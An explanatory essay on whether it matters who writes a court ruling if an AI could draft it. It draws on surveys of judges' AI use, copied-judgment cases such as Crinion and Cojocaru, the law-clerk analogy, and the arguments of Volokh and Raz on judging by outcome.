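# Does it matter who writes a court ruling if an AI could draft a better one?

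## Rulings, legitimacy and the use of AI in courts

Judges have long had help writing their rulings, mostly from clerks and assistants, but until recently all of that help was human. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write an entire ruling. In the experiment behind *Judge AI* (2026), one such model decided cases competently by applying precedent correctly. Results like that make it reasonable to ask whether it would matter who wrote a ruling if an AI could write one as well as a judge, or better. On the outcome view it would not, because only the quality of a ruling counts. Opponents of this view think that authorship matters as well, but they give different reasons. Some appeal to democratic self-rule, some to the need for a person who answers for the ruling, some to what a ruling expresses when a person makes it, and some to the skills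 that judges lose when they stop writing.

### The parts of a ruling

A ruling has two parts, the outcome and the reasons. The outcome settles who wins and what must happen next, such as a tenant leaving by the end of the month or an insurer paying a claim. The reasons are the court's written justification. They usually set out the facts the court accepts, the legal rule it applies and the steps that lead from these to the outcome, and they answer the losing side's arguments. Courts sometimes give little or no reasoning, for instance in routine procedural orders. Where a home or a person's liberty is at stake, lawyers generally expect reasons, because the losing side needs them to build an appeal and the higher court needs them to find any mistake.

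A ruling's reasons also affect people other than the two parties. In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, the reasons of a higher court bind lower courts in later, similar cases, a practice known as precedent. In civil-law systems, such as those of France and Germany, a past ruling seldom formally binds later courts, though judges tend to follow a settled line of decisions. Knowing only that one tenant kept her flat helps a later judge very little, because the judge needs the explanation. Whoever words the reasons therefore has a small share in making the law. This is true to some degree even in the lowest courts, whose rulings formally bind only the parties, because lawyers cite those rulings too.

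### Why a ruling needs legitimacy

A court's legitimacy is its moral standing to bind people with its rulings. Even a mediocre ruling by a judge changes the parties' legal position, which a law professor's brilliant analysis of the dispute cannot do. If the losing side refuses to comply, officers of the state can seize money or evict someone from a flat. The loser has to obey even while believing that the court got it wrong and, once the time for an appeal has run out, usually even if the court did get it wrong.

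In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) begin by asking what justifies some people holding power over others in a society of free and equal people. They consider automated decision systems of every sort, from bail assessments to university admissions. They argue that scholars who set out to study whether such systems are legitimate often study instead whether the public accepts them, or whether they are fair, accurate, expert or efficient.

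A good AI judge would do best on accuracy. Stone and Mittelstadt use the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who exercises a power, how they exercise it and what they use it for. Accuracy and fairness concern how a power is exercised, while legitimacy concerns who may exercise it, such as why Magistrate Smith may set a defendant's bail conditions when Joe may not. Showing that Joe would set them more sensibly does not answer that question. Their main illustration is a friend who is bad with money. Even if you invest well, care about the friend and would make better financial choices than they do, you are not entitled to take over their accounts.

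The illustration is persuasive, but it fits a courtroom only loosely. The friend's money is the friend's own business, so anyone who steps in is intruding, whereas a dispute between a landlord and a tenant is not either party's alone to decide, and an outsider has to settle it. The parties can ask why this outsider should settle it rather than another, so Smith and Joe are the better comparison. Smith's advantage over Joe is that the law appointed her. It is still an open question whether the law could appoint a machine, and whether the appointment would carry the same moral weight.

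Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge that some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson, do not separate legitimacy from good results. These philosophers hold that power is legitimate when it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative. On that account, a machine that judged better than any available human would have a strong claim to serve as a judge. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that people can still have a moral complaint when the results are good. They point to apartheid South Africa, where the illegitimate state was justified in enforcing the law against murder but gained no right to rule by doing so. Conversely, when a properly appointed judge makes an honest mistake, most people think that her ruling still binds until a higher court corrects it.

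Public acceptance is the other thing that people confuse with legitimacy. Social scientists, following Max Weber, often call an institution legitimate to the extent that people believe it is. Philosophers call this descriptive legitimacy; perceived legitimacy is a plainer name for it, and surveys and experiments can measure it. These beliefs can be mistaken. Stone and Mittelstadt mention Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They expect automated systems to produce more mistaken beliefs of this kind than most institutions do, because people stop questioning what they use every day, because computation looks objective, and because companies keep the workings of their systems secret. A poll in which most litigants said they would trust an AI judge would be useful, since courts depend on people's willingness to comply, but it would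 not settle whether the AI judge had any right to rule on them.

Stone and Mittelstadt also argue that someone who already holds a legitimate power may use new tools to exercise it, and needs a fresh justification only when automation brings a new party into the relationship or changes the power itself. Their example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In their view, it gave its developer, Northpointe, an influence over pretrial detention that had previously belonged to the state. So for any use of AI in court, one can ask whether the judge is still exercising her own power with a better tool or whether some of that power has passed to someone else.

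### How a language model drafts a ruling

A large language model is a program that developers train on a very large amount of text to predict the likely next word or part of a word, and then train further to follow instructions. To draft a ruling, a user gives the model the case file, the relevant law and a request, and it generates the text piece by piece, basing each piece on everything before it. Many current systems also search legal databases and work through intermediate steps before producing the draft.

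Under this procedure, either the judge or the model can choose the outcome. The judge can tell the model that the landlord wins, or that the tenant wins, and ask for reasons. In a close case she will get a fluent draft either way. The finished page may look the same whether she or the model chose the winner.

Fluent writing also makes mistakes harder to notice. A model can invent a court case and cite it in perfect form. One American judge described a law clerk who, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write a memo on a question she had already researched; ten of the eleven cases it cited did not exist. Another judge had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. Both judges were replying to a survey in December 2025 and neither identified the tool, so their accounts are poor evidence about the best systems now available. But they do show why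 a judge cannot check a draft just by reading it.

### How far judges use AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey sent to 502 judges, randomly chosen from the 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges in the United States. The researchers know of no earlier study of AI use based on a random sample of federal judges, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*. Of the 112 judges who replied, 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) puts daily use at 5.4%.

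Most of this use does not involve writing rulings. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Only 1.8% of the judges, or two people, said they used AI to draft documents that they file in cases, such as orders and opinions. Another 1.8% said they used it to make decisions, and 4.5% said they used it to inform decisions.

The survey's response rate was 22.3%, and only six appeals judges replied, too few to say anything about appeals courts, which shape much of the law. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but that figure covers only sampling error and assumes that the judges who replied resemble those who did not. Among the 502 judges surveyed, the share who use AI would be 14% if none of the non-respondents used it and 91% if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but the replies alone cannot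 rule them out. Some judges also gave inconsistent answers. In a separate question, 51% said that they do not use AI in their work, but fifteen of them had just reported using particular tools, three of them weekly.

The judges also answered for their staff, whose AI use they may know less about than they think. They reported somewhat more AI use by clerks and others in their chambers than by themselves. Of the judges, 39.8% said their staff used it for legal research, and a few admitted that they did not know. About a fifth formally prohibit their staff from using AI, while 24.1% have no official policy. Since clerks write many first drafts in American courts, the 1.8% may understate how much AI text reaches judges.

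The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* describes thirteen interviews with state and federal judges in October and November 2025. All of those judges were using generative AI, and some used it to help draft written work, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. The interviewers chose them as early adopters, so the interviews show what is possible more than what is usual. By March 2026, federal judges were exploring AI for jury instructions and for procedural histories, the part of an opinion that recounts how a case reached the court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead* (2026).

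Comparable figures from other countries are scarce, and most count AI tools rather than the judges who use them. In Brazil, the National Council of Justice (CNJ) reports in its *Relatório de IA no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) that AI projects were in operation at 33 courts, 64.7% of those that answered. A companion document, CNJ's *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025), counts 82 projects that generate text, such as summaries and draft documents. IT staff filled in most of the forms, so the count is a better guide to what courts have installed than to how judges use it. Justen's *Uso de IA pelos Tribunais e Juízes Brasileiros* (2026), a law firm's account of a 2024 CNJ report, says that about half of judges and court staff had used generative AI.

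Judges in England and Wales now have Microsoft's Copilot assistant on their own computer platform, and Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) warns that AI deployment in the justice system is moving faster than independent evidence about its effects. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, CEPEJ, keeps a register of digital tools for courts and lawyers, which had 176 entries when CEPEJ adopted its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) in June. Of the 51 tools added for 2025, 33 support decisions in some way, and one, from Bulgaria, generates draft judicial acts from selected case law. CEPEJ adds that countries have no systematic way of collecting data on what these tools change. Use also varies by country, and Albania reported in CCJE's *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026), a set of answers from European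 judiciaries, that its courts use no AI.

Some sources, such as UNDP's *Asia-Pacific risks widening justice gaps without action*, also cite a worldwide figure of 44%, which comes from a UNESCO survey across 96 countries. According to DCAF's *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (2026), the survey dates from late 2023 and covered prosecutors as well as judges. The figure is therefore too old and too broad to describe judges today.

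### One ruling, produced in four ways

Suppose a tenant falls behind on her rent during a hospital stay, and her landlord asks the court to evict her. The statute allows relief from eviction for "good cause" but does not define the phrase. She loses. According to the ruling, she was ill, but she told the landlord nothing for three months although she was able to, and illness without any notice is not good cause. Another court might reasonably have decided the other way. Now suppose the same ruling, word for word, is produced in four different ways.

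| Version | Who settles the outcome | Who words the reasons | What the judge does with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The judge | The judge | Writes it herself |
| B | The judge | An AI | Checks it and adopts it |
| C | An AI | An AI | Signs it after a quick look |
| D | An AI | An AI | Nothing; no judge takes part |

Version A is how judges traditionally work, leaving clerks aside. Version B is possible for any judge with a current chatbot, although some courts forbid it. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) reports that Quebec's courts have told judges not to let AI draft their reasons, after the press found fake case law in a ruling that a judge there had written with AI.

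No judge is likely to admit to version C, but some real episodes come close to it. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that two American federal judges issued filings with false quotations and false descriptions of a plaintiff's allegations, which they blamed on a clerk and an intern who had used AI. The judges may well have decided the outcomes themselves. But as in C, they signed text that nobody had properly checked, and the lawyers in the cases noticed the errors. Version D remains hypothetical, at least in Europe, where CEPEJ knows of no fully automated decisions without human supervision. The comparison assumes that a statute gives the AI's ruling in D the same force as a court order, since otherwise D would fail simply because the text had no legal effect.

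The four versions now match in everything on the page. In each, the tenant has to leave on the same day for the same stated reasons, and a lawyer who later cites the ruling will cite the same sentences. This leaves the question of what else could differ between them.

C is riskier than B, because a judge who signs after a quick look will sooner or later sign something wrong. That is a good reason for courts to avoid C, but it concerns the quality of rulings over hundreds of cases, so a defender of the outcome view can accept it. In the tenant's case, the text contains no error for a careful judge to catch. Anyone who thinks authorship matters in its own right has to explain what the tenant could still object to in C or D when the ruling against her is, sentence for sentence, the one a conscientious judge would have written.

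## What it means to be the author of a ruling

A person can be the author of a ruling in four senses. She drafts it if she chooses its words. She decides it if she considers the case and settles the outcome. She endorses its reasons if she accepts them as good grounds for the outcome and adopts them as the court's own. She answers for it if other people can criticise, reverse or discipline her over what it says. A judge who writes alone, as in version A of the tenant's case, does all four, so the differences between them matter mainly in the other versions.

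| Version | Who drafts | Who decides | Who endorses the reasons | Who answers for the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The judge | The judge | The judge | The judge |
| B | An AI | The judge | The judge | The judge |
| C | An AI | An AI | No one, beyond a signature | The judge |
| D | An AI | An AI | No one | Unclear; perhaps the legislature or the court service |

Versions B and C have the same text and the same judge's signature. They differ in who decided the case and in whether anyone with the power to decide it believed the reasons. People who say that judges don't write their own rulings anyway are often right about the drafting, but it does not follow that judges also leave it to someone else to decide the case, believe the reasons or sign the ruling.

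### How the four senses come apart

In the essay *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, law professor Re (2024) describes how Colin Birss, a judge of the Court of Appeal in England, asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise an area of law and put the resulting paragraph into his judgment. Birss knew what the paragraph should contain because he had been about to write the same thing. Although ChatGPT drafted it, Birss endorsed it and is responsible for it.

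A judge can also decide a case without endorsing the reasons given for the outcome. On an appeal panel, a judge sometimes votes for the majority's outcome but writes separately because she thinks its reasons are wrong. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), a collection of decisions about copied rulings, includes a stranger example. In *Clifford v. Klein*, a 1983 Maine case, the trial judge chose the winner and asked the winner's lawyer to write the findings without indicating why that side had won. The appeal court sent the case back because it did not believe the lawyer could have guessed the judge's reasoning from the long and partly contradictory evidence.

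Suppose a judge in another town reads the ruling in the tenant's case, finds its account of "good cause" convincing and adopts it in her own case. She endorses the reasons, but she did not write them or evict the tenant, and she will never have to answer for the eviction.

Finally, a judge can answer for text that she neither wrote nor checked. Two American federal judges, for example, had to withdraw and explain opinions that contained false quotations. According to Above the Law's *Judges Admit The Obvious, Concede AI Used For Hallucinated Opinions*, Judge Neals's intern had used ChatGPT and Judge Wingate's clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. The judges had first blamed clerical error.

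### Clerks and unsigned opinions

American law clerks are mostly recent law graduates who work for one judge for a year or two. Re writes that they ghostwrite the vast majority of judicial opinions and remain officially anonymous. He compares a judge's chambers to an art studio in which a master manages the apprentices' work and then signs it. He calls the opinions "ratified rationalizations", meaning justifications that someone else writes and the judge officially adopts.

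Clerks have probably changed what rulings look like. Re notes that US Supreme Court justices with clerks and laptops have tended to produce opinions that are longer, contain more citations and resemble one another more. Clerks and laptops may not have contributed equally to this change, but how judges produce their opinions does seem to affect the text.

American courts can issue an opinion *per curiam* ("by the court"), with no judge named as its author. In Reason's *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk*, the law professor Orin Kerr imagines a panel of three judges, Ay, Bee and Cee. Their ruling is equally binding as precedent whichever judge signs it, or if none does, because its force comes from the panel's authority and from the formalities. Even when Cee signs, lawyers read the opinion as the view of all three, and it may contain sentences that Ay and Bee merely found tolerable.

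Richard Posner, an influential American appeals judge, did not think judges deceive the public by issuing rulings that their clerks wrote. Saenz (2014) reports his view in *El Plagio de los jueces en las Sentencias*, an Argentine article on whether judges can plagiarise. Posner thought of plagiarism as a kind of fraud, in which a writer passes off someone else's work as his own to a reader who cares about the difference. A scholar's readers care, because scholars get credit for originality. Posner believed that readers of a ruling want to know what the court decided, and do not mind whether a clerk or the judge wrote it. He may be right about lawyers looking for a precedent, but people who have just lost a case sometimes mind very much.

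### Rulings copied from the winning side

Lawyers for the winning side have also written rulings, sometimes at the judge's request. A federal appeals court condemned the practice in *Chicopee v. Kendall* in 1961, after hearing that the winner's lawyer often prepared the opinion in South Carolina's state courts. Saenz describes a more recent dispute from Florida, where an appeals court overturned a $145 billion verdict against the tobacco industry. An objection that more than 86% of the decision came from the industry's own brief was rejected in a short order.

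*Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) is the leading American case. The plaintiff said that a city had refused her a job because she was a woman. The trial judge sent out a short memorandum with his main findings in her favour and told her lawyer to write a fuller set consistent with them. The city responded at length, and the judge then issued findings that differed considerably from the lawyer's draft. Because of how he had produced them, the appeals court examined the findings more strictly than usual. The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake. It criticised judges who copy the winning side's proposed findings word for word, particularly when those findings cite no evidence, but said that even copied findings count as the court's own. An appeals court may overturn them only if they are "clearly erroneous", meaning that it is firmly convinced of a mistake and does not merely prefer a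 different view.

The *Anderson* test is close to the outcome view, since it depends mainly on whether the findings stand up, but the Supreme Court also remarked that it had no reason to doubt that the findings were "the judge's own considered conclusions". Lower courts have treated independent judgment as a requirement. In *Andre v. Bendix*, also from 1985, a trial judge had adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of one side's brief, spelling mistakes included, and his ruling cited numbered "Facts" that appeared nowhere in it. The winner's lawyers pointed to about 94 small changes the judge had made, which persuaded the appeals court that he had at least read the brief, but the court still thought the findings inadequate.

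American courts are stricter when a judge copies one side's proposed opinion as well as its findings of fact. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), a trial judge issued an almost exact copy of the winning side's proposed opinion. The appeals court refused to accept this, saying that an opinion explains why the judge reached the decision and shows the parties that the judge wrestled with their arguments. In terms of the four senses, the court worried that nobody could tell whether the judge had endorsed the reasons or had only wanted the outcome.

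In the English case *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), a father and son owed a trading company more than €2 million. The judge took the Word file of the closing submissions from the company's barrister, edited it lightly and issued it as his judgment. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013), the Crinions showed that 94% of the judgment's content came from the barrister. Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for “plagiarism” of Counsel’s closing submissions* (2013) explains that they appealed on the ground that a serious procedural irregularity had made the decision unjust. Lord Justice Underhill called the judge's method "thoroughly bad practice". Sir Stephen Sedley added that the main function of a reasoned judgment is arguably to explain to the losers why they have lost, and that even a party with a hopeless case deserves this much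 respect.

The Crinions still lost because the judges thought the ruling contained just enough of the trial judge's own work to show that he had engaged with the defence. According to New Law Journal's digest, *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013), the standard they applied was that a judge may use a lawyer's submissions extensively, with proper acknowledgement, even for the reasoning that settles the case, but must make clear that he has fully considered the other side and used his own judgment. Chong (2022), however, argues in *Justice Shortchanged?* that heavy copying from one litigant gives the other a justified grievance even if the judge acknowledges the source.

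According to The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses*, the Crinions' lawyers argued that it was "of its nature unknowable" whether the judge had really thought for himself, and that the impression a judgment gives is therefore what matters. The appeal failed, so a bad impression was evidently not enough. But the lawyers were right that a judge's thinking is hard to know, because an appeal court has to infer it from the text and the trial record.

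The Supreme Court of Canada faced the same problem on 24 May 2013 in *Cojocaru v British Columbia Women's Hospital*, a case about a child injured at birth. The trial judge had copied 321 of his 368 paragraphs from the family's submissions, according to Mondaq's *Judicial cut and paste as acceptable as ever*, and an appeal court had ordered a new trial. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and restored part of the trial judge's decision. It held that judges are presumed to be honest and impartial, and that copying alone, even without attribution, does not defeat this presumption. A court can set the ruling aside only if the copying would lead a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, to conclude that the judge did not put his mind to the issues and decide them impartially and independently. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) found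 the result unsurprising because judges are short of time and the practice was already common.

None of these courts required judges to write rulings in their own words. The courts in *Crinion* and *Cojocaru* required the judge to make the decision, and the court in *Anderson* took that requirement for granted. So a judge who uses AI as in version B has a good deal of precedent on her side. In one respect she is better placed than the judges in these cases, because they took text from an advocate whose job was to make one side look right, while an AI system that reads both sides' papers has no client in the dispute.

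Another objection does apply to AI. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), a federal appeals court said that a judge who adopts a whole brief hides which arguments persuaded him and why he rejected the others. A fluent AI draft can hide the same things, and its use is harder to detect. Sedley observed that information technology had made copying seductively easy to do and embarrassingly easy to prove. The Crinions could prove it by comparing the judgment with the barrister's submissions, but parties seldom have the judge's exchange with a chatbot. Unless the judge discloses it, they have to rely on a slip, such as an invented case or the stray chatbot phrase that led an appeal court in Chubut, Argentina, to annul a conviction.

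### The one who decides must hear

Under an older American rule, an official may not simply sign a decision that other people have really made. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum fees that agencies could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. An examiner took the testimony, an Acting Secretary heard the oral argument, and the Secretary signed the order. The agencies alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence, had not considered their briefs, and knew about the case only from talking to his staff without the agencies present. The lower court would not let them try to prove this. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed because the order would be invalid if the allegations were true. Later courts quote the opinion's phrase "the one who decides must hear."

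The rule allows an examiner to take the evidence and competent subordinates to sift and analyse it. Counsel quoted the U.S. Supreme Court's own words on this point when the dispute returned to it in *Morgan v. United States* (1938). This time the court declared the order void, because the Secretary had not given the agencies the full hearing that the statute required. An AI summary of the trial bundle is much like the work of those subordinates, if the judge also considers the evidence herself.

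*Morgan* dealt with a government official acting under a particular statute, so it does not directly govern judges, but its principle still gives the tenant an objection to version C. The judge may have listened to her account of the hospital stay at the hearing, but nothing the judge heard influenced the outcome. Version D is less clear. The court said that if the law allowed the Secretary to pass his duty to an assistant, the assistant would have to make the order as well as conduct the hearing. The rule therefore forbids separating the hearing from the decision. A statute that openly put an AI in charge of both would satisfy it if processing a case file counts as hearing someone, which many opponents of AI judges would deny.

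### The clerk argument

Judges already sign rulings that their clerks write. A tempting argument for letting an AI draft them too is that judges may let clerks do it, and an AI's draft does not differ in kind from a clerk's.

Kerr's remarks about the three-judge panel come from an April 2026 exchange on a related question. He had asked an AI system to compare two transcripts of Aaron Burr's 1807 treason trial, and it produced a memo. In *What To Do With AI-Generated Legal Scholarship?*, Kerr (2026) wondered whether he was the memo's author, its co-author or just the person who had prompted it. Another law professor, Daniel Solove, wrote to ask how Kerr differed from a judge, who directs the writing of opinions and signs them. On this view, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is just a law clerk.

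Solove used courts as an analogy for scholarship, and Kerr replied that the two differ. He said that a judicial opinion is an exercise of government power, and the institution's message matters more than the individual's, whereas a scholarly article tells readers what the scholar thinks. He compared the scholar to a jazz musician who stands up for a solo. If she plays a John Coltrane recording on her phone instead, the audience feels cheated, however good the recording is. Kerr added that such norms are open to debate and that, at least in his own scholarship, the AI had done more than carry out his instructions.

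His reply makes AI drafting easier to defend in court than in a law review, though he does not say so. If it doesn't matter which of three judges wrote an opinion, or whether a clerk wrote all of it, it is hard to see why an AI's draft should be worth less once the panel has adopted it. But the argument is about legal force, which no one disputes in versions A to C. It also suits an appeal panel better than the tenant's judge, who sits alone and needs no colleague's agreement to issue the ruling.

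The first premise of the clerk argument accurately describes practice, at least in the United States. As a moral claim, it holds only if the judge does the deciding, because the copied-judgment cases let others supply the words only on that condition. Some people might also conclude that if an AI's draft seems objectionable and is no different from a clerk's, perhaps judges should rely less on clerks. Defenders of the argument usually assume that readers are comfortable with clerks, but many litigants may not know how much clerks write.

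The second premise depends on what makes clerks acceptable. Supervision does not distinguish them from AI, because it depends more on the judge than on the drafter. The cases of Judge Neals's intern and Judge Wingate's clerk show how loosely judges can supervise, and a careful judge could go through an AI's draft line by line. Training no longer distinguishes them either. Clerks have law degrees, but the model in the *Judge AI* experiment applied precedent correctly, and Re already thought in 2024 that AI systems were more versatile writers than clerks.

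AI models differ from clerks more clearly in scale. A judge has a handful of clerks, who leave after a year or two, and a clerk's odd views about eviction law affect only that judge's rulings. One model can draft for hundreds of courts at once. Re warns that consistent skews in an AI's recommendations can bias the judges who use it, and a skew shared by hundreds of judges could change the law on "good cause" without any court having decided to change it. Testing could partly remedy this. Re points out that courts could test AI tools for bias in ways that would be impractical with human clerks, and one model is easier to test than a thousand clerks. But someone has to run the tests and decide what an unbiased answer would be.

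Re makes a related point about the resistance a judge may meet from a clerk, who may have a stubborn style or a view of her own and may tell the judge that a draft is wrong. An AI tool carries out the instruction, so the judge has one less occasion to reconsider. The judge can ask the tool for objections, but a good clerk will raise them without being asked.

Clerks also owe duties to the court. They must keep its secrets and stay out of cases in which they have an interest, and the judge can dismiss them. A litigant can complain about a clerk's ties to a law firm, as one did in a 2011 federal misconduct complaint that Saenz describes. Judges don't check everything, and these duties give them some reason to trust the parts of a clerk's draft they haven't checked. An AI model has no career to lose, and the company behind it owes its duties mainly to customers and shareholders. Contracts, audits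 and publicly owned models could give judges some of the same reason to trust AI drafts, but most courts would have to set these up first.

The second premise is therefore weak on numbers and duties, but this justifies conditions on AI drafting and does not show that it is wrong in principle. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only version B, because clerks may draft rulings but have never been allowed to decide cases.

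### What happens when anyone can write an opinion

Drafting a ruling and deciding it are easier to separate in theory than in practice. Re divides an appeal decision into the legal rule, the result and the opinion. For each of these, a judge can work independently, take guidance from an AI or delegate the choice to it. She might choose the result herself, ask for advice on the rule and leave the opinion to the AI. But the parts affect one another. Judges sometimes realise that their intended result is wrong when they find that the opinion "will not write". Re expects this to happen less often with AI, because an AI can produce a plausible opinion for nearly any result, and a plausible draft itself influences the judge. Drafting has been one of the ways judges decide cases, so a judge who gives it up may decide less than she believes.

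Re expects opinions to become so easy to produce that courts can add explanations to the one-line orders they now issue without reasons. Those explanations might have little to do with why the judge ruled as she did. People who use AI every day will also know that a judge can get persuasive reasons for either side of a contested case. In his bleakest scenario, they stop reading opinions and evaluate courts by who voted for a result, who applauds it and what it will lead to, much as they would a legislature. He also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which each side uses AI to make the best available argument and the right answer becomes easier to see.

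Re thinks that courts might respond by giving up AI writing tools, and perhaps by returning to oral rulings from the bench, to keep the authority that comes with authorship. Human skill matters less to litigants than to chess players, who still admire grandmasters although computers beat them all. Spectators enjoy chess as a contest of skill, but few litigants go to court to see how skilled the judge is. Re is also suspicious of judges' motives for giving up AI, since judges who praise human wisdom are also defending their own jobs.

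He presents all this as an exercise of imagination, and the evidence so far is mixed. Quebec's courts have told judges not to let AI draft their reasons, which fits his prediction of resistance. Few American federal judges admit to drafting with AI, so readers there have not yet had much AI-written judicial prose to become cynical about. His assumption that AI would write charmingly long before it could reliably make its own decisions has dated quickly, as the results in *Judge AI* suggest that the gap is closing. That makes version D a more serious option than it was when he wrote.

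### Can there be law without an intending author?

Many legal philosophers would object to version D at an earlier stage. They hold that a legal text expresses what some authority intended. A language model intends nothing, so on their view its output could look like a ruling without being one. Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, agree that language models have no intentions, but argue that a text can be law without an intention behind it. Their reason is that models do produce texts that work as legal texts, and people can interpret those texts to find out what they require. They also note that legal theory already recognises custom, which becomes law without anyone setting out to make it.

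They open with a case from Porto Alegre, Brazil. In 2023 a city councillor, Ramiro Rosário, typed a 49-word prompt into ChatGPT and received a complete draft law with its justification. He revealed where it had come from only after the 35-member council had adopted it. The example supports only part of the thesis. No human composed the sentences, but the councillors intended to enact them, and a defender of intention can say that this is the intention that counts. The same defence works for the judge who adopts an AI's draft in version B, and perhaps for the one who signs hastily in C. D is the only version in which no one intends to make the particular ruling, although the legislature intended the AI's rulings to be binding.

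If Rabanos and Spaić are right, the text in version D can be law even without an intending author. That would defeat one quick argument against AI judges, but it leaves open whether the AI had any right to rule on the tenant's case.

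## The case for judging a ruling only by its quality

If a text can be law without an author who has intentions, a defender of the outcome view can ask the tenant why she cares who wrote the ruling against her. The argument that she shouldn't care has four steps.

1. Courts exist to give people correct outcomes and sound reasons. Everything else about judges, including their appointment and their oath, is a means to that end.
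2. Readers can tell good rulings from bad ones without knowing who produced them.
3. An AI system can produce rulings at least as good as those of the judges it would replace.
4. A ruling binds the parties if they do better by following it than by acting on their own view of the dispute.

If all of this is true, the tenant has no more to complain about in version D than in version A.

### Volokh's contest between judges and machines

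The law professor Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, defended most of this argument as a thought experiment about software that might never exist. He argues that if a machine diagnoses illnesses reliably enough, patients should use it, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. He thinks the same about judging, but he would require an AI judge to write out its reasons, because people often accept a human judge's unexplained decision out of trust in her character and her oath, and an AI has neither.

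Volokh proposes testing whether an AI is good enough with a contest called the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. The AI and perhaps ten judges of average ability would write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, would assess the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The AI passes if it does at least as well as the average contestant. It doesn't have to beat the best judge because it would usually replace an ordinary one. Anyone proposing an AI for a supreme court would have to compare it with the experienced appeal judges who normally get that job.

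The panel members ask whether an opinion persuades them that its result is legally correct. Admiring its craft does not count. Volokh prefers this test to asking whether the result is correct, because lawyers often disagree about that, and a single lawyer may think several answers defensible. If an AI keeps convincing experienced judges that its results are right, he cannot see what they would mean by calling it bad at judging. For finding facts, he proposes a different contest, using recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers already know what happened.

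Volokh expects courts to adopt AI judges gradually. An AI would first draft opinions for outcomes a judge has chosen. Later it would write the best opinion it could for each possible outcome and recommend the outcome whose opinion was most persuasive. If judges found that they almost never changed its drafts, they could stop checking each one, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's briefs once she becomes a partner. He thinks this might also remove some human prejudices, such as favoring good-looking litigants or lawyers who gave money to the judge's election campaign. The United States would have to amend its constitution before using AI judges, and he suggests trying AI in arbitration, where the parties can agree to it. He also expects some public hostility, which experimenters have since measured, but treats it as a practical problem.

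Volokh's argument depends on his view of what judges are for. Some critics object that an AI cannot really follow a rule, because it has no commitment to the rule and no part in the way of life that gives the rule its meaning. Volokh replies by imagining two machines. Judge Hal applies the legal rules as a textbook says a judge should. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents. If Robby's opinions persuade the panel more often, Volokh would choose Robby. He values oaths and personal honour too, but only because they tend to produce fair results. He calls this a form of utilitarianism, in the limited sense that he chooses a way of judging by its results. A panel of Kantians could use his contest to find the AI that best respects people's rights. People who think authorship matters in its own right reject this starting point, so no result of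 the contest would persuade them.

Even on Volokh's own terms, persuasion is a shaky measure of a system that can write well for either side. Re warned that an AI can produce a plausible opinion for nearly any result. A panel that finds the ruling for the landlord convincing might have found a ruling for the tenant just as convincing, and it will not know unless it reads both. Volokh responds to worries about manipulation by pointing out that retired judges have spent decades resisting trained persuaders. That experience would help against a crude appeal to emotion, but less in a close case where both sides have a respectable argument. Showing the panel the AI's best opinion for each side would be fairer, and Volokh's design makes this easy because the AI has to write both anyway.

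### Why a better ruling might also bind

A panel's approval shows at most that a ruling is good, which does not by itself make it binding. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, takes up the missing step by asking what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception of authority, is that authorities earn their standing by helping the people they direct. He sets two main conditions:

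- **Normal justification.** You would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following the authority's directives than by working out for yourself what those reasons require.
- **Independence.** The matter is one on which it is more important to act correctly than to decide for yourself.

A pharmacist easily meets both conditions when she tells a customer which of his medicines not to take together. He already has a reason to avoid harmful combinations, she knows far more about them than he does, and he gives up nothing valuable by leaving the question to her.

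Raz adds that an authority should base its directives on the reasons people already have, and that a directive then replaces those reasons rather than just adding to them. His example is two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. "They ought to do as he says because he says so," Raz writes, in a passage quoted in Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*.

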